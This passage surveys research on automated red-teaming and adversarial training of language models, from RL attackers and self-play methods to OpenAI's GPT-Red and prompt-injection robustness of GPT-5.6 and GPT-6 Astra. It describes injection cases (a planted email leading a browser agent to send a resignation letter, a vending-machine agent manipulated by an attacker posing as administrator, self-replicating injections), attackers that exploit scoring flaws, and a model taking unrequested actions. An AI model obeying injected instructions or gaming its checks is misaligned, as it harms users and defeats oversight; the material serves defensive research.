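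A later comparison was much less favourable to latent adversarial training. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested the method on harmless requests that sound harmful. The share that Llama 3.1 8B answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%, and the share that Qwen2.5-7B answered fell from 94.8% to 55.2%. The models and test requests differ from those in the table, so both results can be correct. But a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so a low rate means little unless the model is also tested on harmless requests.

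Newer methods have replaced these. MixAT, a 2025 method described in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), adds some real token attacks to the embedding perturbations and uses a similar amount of compute. OpenAI now uses a trained attacker for its production models, as Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe in *GPT-Red*.

### A classifier's verdict as the reward

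Gradient searches tended to produce nonsense, but Perez, Huang and colleagues wanted questions that ordinary users might ask. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), they used one copy of Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, to write questions and a chatbot based on the same model to answer them. A smaller classifier then estimated the probability r that each answer was offensive.

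This fits the reinforcement learning framework closely. Each token of the question is an action, the finished question is an episode, and the reward is

$$-\log(1-r),$$

which is 0.7 when r is 0.5 and 4.6 when r is 0.99. The chatbot and the classifier are part of the attacker's environment, so the chatbot's weights can be secret and a short program can replace the classifier.

Without any training, the attacker wrote 500,000 questions, and 3.7% of them drew an offensive answer from the chatbot. Reinforcement learning raised the share to more than 40%. Perez and colleagues trained only the attacker, not the chatbot.

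### Collapse onto a few attacks

In that most successful run, 78% of the questions contained the same word. The attacker had found one pattern that worked and kept using it. Its reward encouraged this, since the hundredth copy of a successful question received the same reward as the first. This is a problem for adversarial training because the defender then learns to resist only that pattern.

The usual countermeasure is a penalty for moving away from the original language model, which Perez and colleagues already used. With p for the attacker's probability of a question and p₀ for the original model's, the attacker in effect maximises

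$$\text{reward} - \beta \log \frac{p}{p_0}.$$

A larger β keeps the questions more varied but makes them less effective. With the strongest penalty tested, the questions were about as difficult and as diverse as those of paid human testers. But the penalty favours ordinary language and doesn't reward new ideas.

Other researchers have rewarded variety directly. In 2024 Beutel and colleagues added a reward based on how far apart attacks lie in an embedding space. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting attacks as effective and diverse. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) reports that with a diversity reward, attacks became more varied and more successful on new goals in some runs, but training became less stable and some runs collapsed.

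Padmakumar and colleagues got most of the variety in their attacks from the attacker's instructions. Their attacker, Qwen3-8B, receives a goal in plain language, such as getting a model to write malware, and a specific example and suggested disguise written by a larger model. The larger model also writes the criteria a judge uses to decide whether the attack worked. The reward is 1 for a success, 0 for a failure and −0.2 for output that does not contain a properly formatted attack.

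They trained it with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which doesn't use a critic. GRPO samples several attacks for the same instructions, subtracts the group's average reward from each attack's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four attacks earn 0, 0, 0 and 1, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the successful attack counts as +1.73 and each failure as −0.58. If all four fail, they all count as zero and the attacker learns nothing from them.

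The attacker that did best on the validation tests succeeded 85% of the time on goals it had trained on, up from 34% before training. On new goals, its success rate rose only from 21% to 29%, although another version reached 38%. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, because fixed detection programs judged the new goals and a language model judged the familiar ones. In earlier experiments, the team used a single detection program as the reward, and the attacker more often learned to satisfy the program with simple attacks. The team did not train a defender either.

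### One model in both roles

Liu and colleagues' Self-RedTeam trains one model as both attacker and defender at the same time. As the attacker, the model rewrites a harmful or harmless request, and as the defender, it answers the rewritten request. It can reason before each move, and the other role does not see that reasoning.

A separate classifier, WildGuard, judges whether the rewritten request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. The defender gains a fixed reward for a harmless answer and loses the same amount for a harmful one. It gains a second reward for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses that amount for doing the opposite. The attacker competes for both rewards, so it can win by provoking a needless refusal as well as a harmful answer. It also earns a bonus when its rewritten request stays in the same category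 as the original, harmful or harmless.

The idea comes with a guarantee for a simplified version of the game, in which a reward model scores each answer and a plain refusal scores zero. At equilibrium, no prompt draws an answer with a negative score. If one did, the attacker could send only that prompt and push the defender's expected score below zero. That can't happen at equilibrium, because the defender could refuse everything and score zero. However, training may not reach an equilibrium, and the guarantee covers only safety as measured by the reward model.

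Liu and colleagues trained five models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the success rate of jailbreaks from the WildJailbreak collection fell from 74% to 37%, and the success rate of PAIR fell from 22% to 11%. But an attack that plans over several turns of conversation still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%.

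They also trained a defender on a fixed set of attacks, and WildJailbreak prompts succeeded against it 51% of the time. Prompts from another collection, DAN, succeeded about 10% of the time against both defenders. Self-play took 44% to 48% longer than training on the fixed attacks.

Self-play also made the attacker repeat itself less. An attacker trained against a frozen defender used one tactic in 86% of its attacks, while the self-play attacker used no tactic in more than 30%. A tactic that works against a frozen defender keeps earning a reward, but in self-play the defender learns to resist it, so the attacker has to find another.

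Self-play alone made performance in ordinary conversation worse. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4o, the 14-billion-parameter model's win rate dropped from 36.9% to 21.0%. Liu and colleagues therefore mixed in training on the original model's own answers to ordinary prompts, which brought the rate to 38.1%. Even with this addition, Llama 3.1 8B's win rate fell from 24.7% to 21.4%.

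### Two models with different goals

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) objected to both the shared model and the zero-sum reward. They argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is already unsafe as a defender. And if the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, the attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a helpful answer.

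AdvGame uses two separate models and swaps their goals instead of making the attacker's objective the negative of the defender's. On a harmful request, the defender should steer the user to safe, related information, and the attacker's goal is to make it comply. On a harmless request, the defender should comply, and the attacker's goal is to make it decline. Gibberish helps neither player. A judge checks that the attacker has kept the meaning of the original request, and an attack that changes the meaning always loses to one that keeps it.

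The judge picks the better of two responses, because language models compare responses more reliably than they score them. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then makes the preferred response more probable relative to the other. To stabilise training, the attacks and responses come from a copy of each learner whose weights are a slowly changing average of that learner's weights.

The team then attacked the finished Qwen2.5-7B defenders directly. These are the success rates:

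| Defender | PAIR | TAP | GCG | AdvGame's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% | 40.9% |
| AdvGame | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% | 11.3% |

AdvGame's defender trained on readable attacks and resists them well, but GCG's unreadable attacks still succeed a quarter of the time. R2D2 showed the opposite pattern, resisting GCG better than readable attacks. Paulus and colleagues accept AdvGame's weakness to GCG and suggest leaving unreadable attacks to filters like the one Jain's group tested.

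The last column also shows why a trained attacker is useful for text, even though trained generators could save little computation on images. GCG needs hundreds of thousands of model evaluations for each attack, while AdvGame's attacker wrote only ten prompts per request and was nearly as effective against the original model. On Llama 3.1 8B it was weaker, at 34.4% compared with 42.8% for GCG.

How much of the defender's robustness comes from the attacker's learning is a separate matter, and here the team ran the comparison that RARL had lacked. They removed one component at a time and measured the success of fixed collections of jailbreaks:

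| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores each response separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No averaging of weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

Training against an attacker that never learned to jailbreak gave most of the benefit. Letting the attacker learn halved the remaining failures on WildJailbreak but made almost no difference on HarmBench. The form of the judgement and weight averaging both mattered more than whether the attacker learned.

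AdvGame left the Qwen model's general knowledge unchanged, but the model went from answering 100% of WildJailbreak's harmless but suspicious-looking requests to answering 94.4%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share fell from 98.8% to 69.9%, although Paulus and colleagues call the loss of compliance slight.

They also report that Self-RedTeam cut Llama's AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 29.9% to 13.1%, a far larger loss than Liu's group found. They trained the Self-RedTeam model themselves from the published code. If their run did not include the training on ordinary answers, that could explain the difference.

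### Joint training with GRPO

Paulus and colleagues had also tried GRPO and found it unstable. In June 2026 Bullwinkel and colleagues, at Microsoft, got it to work with several changes. They first train only the attacker, against GPT-4.1. The attacker and defender then take turns training, with ten updates each. When both models started untrained, the defender dominated, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones. GRPO provides no training signal when every attack in a group fails, so a weak attacker would give either model little to learn from.

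A judge scores how fully the defender's answer achieves the harmful goal, from 0 to 1. The attacker earns this score, A, and the defender earns 1 − A. The attacker also earns a second reward for staying on the goal and following its assigned strategy, and the defender earns one for helpful answers to harmless requests. The method standardises each kind of reward separately before adding them. Otherwise a reward that varies only between 0.70 and 0.75 would have little effect compared with one that varies between 0 and 1.

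The attackers can also work over several turns, reading the defender's last reply before writing the next message and earning a separate reward for each turn. A 14-billion-parameter attacker with up to five turns succeeded against GPT-4.1 on 91% of HarmBench requests, compared with 79.5% for one limited to a single message. Models that others had stripped of safety training did much worse as attackers, so a model that will write attacks still needs training to write effective ones.

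For joint training the team used single-message attackers and a Qwen2.5-7B defender:

| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 99.2% |
| Trained with a 7-billion-parameter attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% |
| Trained with a 14-billion-parameter attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 88.8% |

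The stronger attacker produced a safer defender that also refused more harmless requests. Scores on general knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. These figures are not comparable with AdvGame's, because the original model's scores differ between the two papers (18.8% and 31.6% on HarmBench).

Results also varied between runs, and three runs are too few to measure the benefit of the attacker's solo training precisely. The average success rate on WildJailbreak was 21.8% with this training (standard deviation 5.4 points) and 32.1% without it (standard deviation 16.9 points).

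The attackers again settled on a few ways of framing a request, even though the defender was learning too. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two methods that keep the choice of tokens more random. One kept the randomness steady but didn't change the dominant strategy, and the other helped slightly but was hard to tune. An attacker can vary its wording and still use the same strategy, so they suggest rewarding new strategies. They suspect the narrow range of attacks explains the defender's weaker results on DAN, whose prompts differ most from those it trained on.

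The defenders' safety scores in that table come from fixed sets of prompts. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge, citing October 2025 work by Nasr and colleagues, that adaptive attackers can defeat defences that have faced only fixed attacks.

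## Self-play at production scale (2025–2026)

Liu, Paulus, Bullwinkel and their colleagues ran their self-play experiments on models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and judged the defender by the text it wrote. Larger commercial models now also browse the web, read email and run programs for users, so an attacker can target their actions as well as their text.

A prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or developer. A direct injection is a chat message that tries to override the developer's rules. An indirect injection appears in outside material the model reads, such as an email or a web page.

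### An attacker for a browser agent

Perez and colleagues' attacker had one goal, to elicit an offensive answer, so a single classifier could reward it. The goal of a prompt injection can be anything the user doesn't want, even something as harmless as a reply in the wrong language, so no single classifier recognises every success. In 2024 Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI addressed this by generating the rewards automatically, as they describe in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*.

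A year later OpenAI had trained an attacker against one of its products, the Atlas browser's agent, which clicks and types on the user's behalf. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains that OpenAI used reinforcement learning because an attack may have to steer the agent through tens or even hundreds of steps, and its success is clear only at the end. Earlier adversaries for robots and games had to be trained with the same kind of delayed reward.

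OpenAI's attacker could send a draft to a simulator before committing to an attack. The simulator ran the browser agent and returned a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI doesn't show this reasoning to users, so its attacker had an advantage over outsiders. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, and a planted email led the agent to send the user's boss a resignation letter instead. OpenAI trained the agent on such attacks and gave the new version to all Atlas users, but it wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

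OpenAI also used trained attackers for its general models. Wallace and colleagues write in their paper on GPT-Red, the latest of these attackers, that the practice began with GPT-5.2. OpenAI's shorter announcement from July 2026 gives GPT-5.3 as the starting point.

### What GPT-Red may change

GPT-Red attacks an agent in the middle of a task. It may change either one tool response, meaning the output of a program the agent calls, such as a search engine, or a small set of files that carry no special authority. For example, it may rewrite one search result, but it may not change how the search tool works or edit the file that holds a user's standing instructions for the agent. These rules limit what the attacker can change, just as ε limits how much an attack can change an image.

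GPT-Red usually receives the user's latest message and the original version of the content it will alter. It can also try a limited number of attacks on the defender. It sometimes gets back the complete record of what the defender did, and often the defender's token probabilities, but it has no access to the defender's weights. Its task is easier than that of most outside attackers, who would usually have to guess the user's request and would rarely see so much of the defender's reaction.

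For most scenarios, the researchers reused tasks on which OpenAI already trained its models to do useful work. They interrupted the agent and let GPT-Red edit the response the agent was about to read. This gave them realistic scenarios in web browsing, email, calendars and programming that they did not have to invent one by one. In some scenarios, GPT-Red had to submit a picture, which it made with an image generator.

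### The training loop

GPT-Red and its defenders learn at the same time. Each round of training has five steps:

1. Choose a task, a defender and the place where the attack will go. Give GPT-Red a goal, such as making the agent delete a directory or send simulated private data to an outside address.
2. Let GPT-Red write attacks, test them on the defender and revise them until it submits one. Discard the test runs.
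3. Check that the attack obeys the rules. An invalid attack earns no reward.
4. Insert the attack and let the defender continue its task from that point.
5. Compute both players' rewards and update both by reinforcement learning.

In the second step, GPT-Red has a computer terminal, so it can write programs that produce and test many variants of an attack. Wallace and colleagues found that, for the same number of queries, an attacker with no special training succeeded more often when it revised one attack in response to the defender's behaviour than when it made independent attempts. The advantage grew with the number of queries.

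### Rewards and safeguards against cheating

For an indirect injection, GPT-Red receives a reward if its attack is valid and achieves its goal, while the defender receives a reward for ignoring the injected instructions and finishing the user's task. The two rewards are not exact opposites, because a defender that stops working whenever it meets suspicious text blocks the attack but receives no reward. This discourages the needless refusals that were a problem with earlier defences.

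For direct injections, a program usually checks whether the defender has broken a rule, for example by revealing a secret number, and one player's gain is often the other's loss. For jailbreaks, a judge scores how close the defender's answer comes to a maximally harmful one. GPT-Red tries to raise this score and the defender to lower it.

Without checks, an attacker could win by editing parts of the record that no real attacker could reach. Programs and language models therefore check each attack, including its format and length where these matter. If GPT-Red replaces a picture, the new picture must still contain the facts the agent needs for the user's task.

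Jailbreaks must pass two more filters. One rejects requests that already contain the harmful material and ask only for something like a translation, since the user would learn nothing new from the answer. The other rejects conversations that no ordinary user would plausibly have.

Some attackers still exploited flaws in the scoring instead of defeating the defender. In one case, the defender had instructions to avoid Unicode symbols, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the checking program would count as a violation. Wallace and colleagues call such tricks common. One of their tests of GPT-5.6 consists of attacks that exploit ambiguous rules or scoring, so a failure on that test is not always a security problem.

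### Many defenders

In preliminary runs with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, as attackers had in work by Perez's and Bullwinkel's groups. The remedy was to add defenders that were each robust to different attacks, so the attacker had to look for the weaknesses of the particular defender it faced.

The researchers tested this by training an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then replaying the attacks that had worked on one defender against the other eight. The replayed attacks sometimes failed, which suggests that the attacker had learned to suit its attacks to the defender.

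In a smaller experiment, one attacker and one defender trained together. The attacker's success rate dropped each time the defender learned to resist a strategy, then recovered as the attacker found another. Early on, the attacker made crude attempts to override the developer's rules, and only later did it imitate the defender's reasoning so that the defender would treat the attacker's text as its own.

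Two players can also produce this pattern by cycling through strategies without improving overall. To rule that out, the researchers tested saved versions of the attacker against earlier and later versions of the defender. Later attackers did better against nearly all of them. By contrast, the adversary that adapted to a retrained KataGo got worse at beating the old one. When only the attacker learned, it became good at beating its training partner but did worse against other defenders.

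For the final run, GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, and faced defenders up to and including GPT-5.5. The run used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning of a recent production model in the GPT-5 series. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest published reinforcement learning run for safety. OpenAI uses GPT-Red only internally because it deliberately trained the model to be good at attacks.

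### Trained attackers against frozen ones

Wallace and colleagues compared three sources of attacks for training a smaller GPT-5 model as a defender. The defender improved fastest and ended up most robust when it trained against an attacker that learned through self-play. The other two attackers were frozen models, which save the computation needed to train an attacker. One was only prompted to attack, while the other could also test its attacks on the defender and revise them.

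This comparison is the most direct evidence for learned adversaries in the GPT-Red work, because it varied the attacker while keeping the general set-up the same. However, it measured only direct injections, and on a much smaller scale than the final run. In AdvGame, an attacker that learned only the output format already provided most of the benefit.

### GPT-Red against people and GPT-5.5

In late 2025, Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition in which people wrote indirect prompt injections. OpenAI rebuilt the competition's scenarios, which differed from those GPT-Red had trained on, and used GPT-5.1 as the target. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human competitors.

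Part of this gap comes from being able to test attacks on the target. GPT-5.5, which wasn't specially trained as an attacker, roughly matched the human competitors when it wrote a single attack, and did much better once it could query the target. GPT-Red did better still, so its training also helped. The researchers caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 also attacked a programming agent in ten data-theft scenarios, three times each. They progressed at a similar rate on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones.

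The most realistic trial involved an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation and then attacked the real agent by posing as an administrator. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to the 50-cent minimum, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

### How robust GPT-5.6 became

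OpenAI finished training GPT-Red and then used it to write attacks for GPT-5.6's training. Only GPT-5.6 was learning at this stage, and it had not been one of the defenders in the self-play. Wallace and colleagues expect attackers and defenders to improve in turn over successive generations, with each more robust model helping to train a stronger attacker.

They tested GPT-5.6 in several ways:

| Test | Source of the attacks | Result for GPT-5.6 |
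|---|---|---|
| Strong attacks, data sets and a domain kept out of training | GPT-Red | Resisted from just over 50% to 89% |
| New attacks in the competition's scenarios | GPT-Red, testing and revising | Fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Attacks that imitate the model's reasoning | An attacker specialised in them | Resisted 95.9% (GPT-5.1: 5.2%) |
| Attacks from the competition | People | Resisted 100%, after correction of one scoring error |

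The first row covers the hardest material. The researchers ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they had succeeded against a defender, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one data set from each domain and the entire domain of programming agents. Some errors in this row may come from ambiguous tasks or faulty scoring, which the researchers say can keep any model below 100%.

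The second row counts individual attempts. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that an August 2026 update to OpenAI's safety documentation put the rate at 3.77% for Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. The two smaller models did slightly better, at 3.32% and 2.94%.

A patient attacker can try many times. If every attempt had an independent 3.77% chance, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be

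$$1 - (1 - 0.0377)^{15} \approx 44\%.$$

Some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, so attempts are not independent. In figures that Anthropic published in February 2026 for an earlier Claude model, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without added safeguards, according to VentureBeat. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would have reached 86% after ten attempts, but it was only 78.6% after 200. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

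Direct injections succeed less often, and OpenAI reports that only 0.05% of GPT-Red's worked on GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also reports that the training did not reduce the model's general abilities or make it refuse more legitimate requests.

### How much of this is due to GPT-Red

The two models behind the jump from 5.2% to 95.9% differ in much more than their exposure to GPT-Red. OpenAI released several models between them, and a more capable model might resist some of these attacks without special training. GPT-5.1 had learned to give the developer's rules priority over a user's, but it had not trained on attacks from a strong automated attacker. GPT-5.6 Sol made a sixth as many errors on the hardest direct test as OpenAI's best model from four months earlier. That is still a large gain, though other changes to the model may also have contributed.

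A second difficulty is that GPT-Red or related attackers supplied both the training attacks and most of the tests. A model could learn to recognise patterns specific to these attackers, much as image classifiers learned the patterns that FGSM adds. Holding back whole data sets and domains guards against memorising particular scenarios, but the attacker's style remains the same. In Go, new adversaries exposed the weakness of retrained programs, but none of the reported tests used a new attacker trained from scratch against the finished GPT-5.6.

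The human attacks are valuable because GPT-Red had no part in writing them. GPT-5.6 resisted all of them, but people had written them for earlier models, and even against GPT-5.1 they had found a working attack in only 13% of scenarios. This is good evidence that the training carried over to attacks by people, but weaker evidence of how well GPT-5.6 would resist people who had studied it, given what Nasr's group had found about adaptive attackers.

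GPT-Red also had less training on images, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks, and Wallace and colleagues call robustness "far from solved". A model that resists other people's instructions can still go beyond the user's own. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take unrequested actions during programming tasks, although it rarely did so.

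### GPT-6 Astra and an outside test

OpenAI continued the method with its next major model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, up from 96.23%, so the attacks' success rate fell by a factor of about 18. Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, so these tests can no longer show much improvement.

The jailbreak tests addressed some of the earlier gaps. Half the prompts in the fixed tests came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. Other attackers could adapt over several turns of conversation. OpenAI had also kept these out of training, and describes them as quite different from the attackers used there. Astra did better against them than earlier models, on a strict measure that counts a model as safe only if it resists all of a given number of attempts.

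Gray Swan, which develops automated attacks and tests, ran an outside comparison using 1,810 injections selected from its 2026 competitions. The injections targeted agents that write code, call tools or operate a computer. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra.

Gray Swan's test confirms the improvement, but Astra still failed in about one scenario in twelve, despite its near-perfect scores on internal tests. The two kinds of test count attempts differently, so the improvements they measure are not directly comparable. Gray Swan also used only existing attacks, and an attacker who had adapted to Astra might have succeeded more often.

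### Other developers and new goals

Other developers also train production models on attacks, but not always with a learned adversary. Wallace and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of reinforcement learning that rewards a model for resisting malicious inputs. In such training, the inputs come from people, prompted language models, or real attacks. They group a 2025 paper by Shi and colleagues on defending Google's Gemini with earlier work in which the attackers were either untrained or trained on narrow goals in few environments.

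Automated attackers also test the protections around a model. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work for many different harmful requests. It planned to keep running such attacks after release.

The goals given to an attacker partly determine what it finds. In June 2026, during work on GPT-5.6, OpenAI's researchers added the goal of making an agent repeat the injection in its own output, where other agents might read it. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), an article in the Chinese trade press, reports that an attacker trained in the style of GPT-Red then found injections that could copy themselves through email and files, much like a computer worm. The attacker and its victim were both versions of a small model, GPT-5.4 mini, but GPT-5.5 was also vulnerable to a related attack.

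OpenAI disclosed the finding on September 25. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that the company had seen no effects beyond simulated tool calls. Self-replication is now one of GPT-Red's goals when it generates attacks for training future models.
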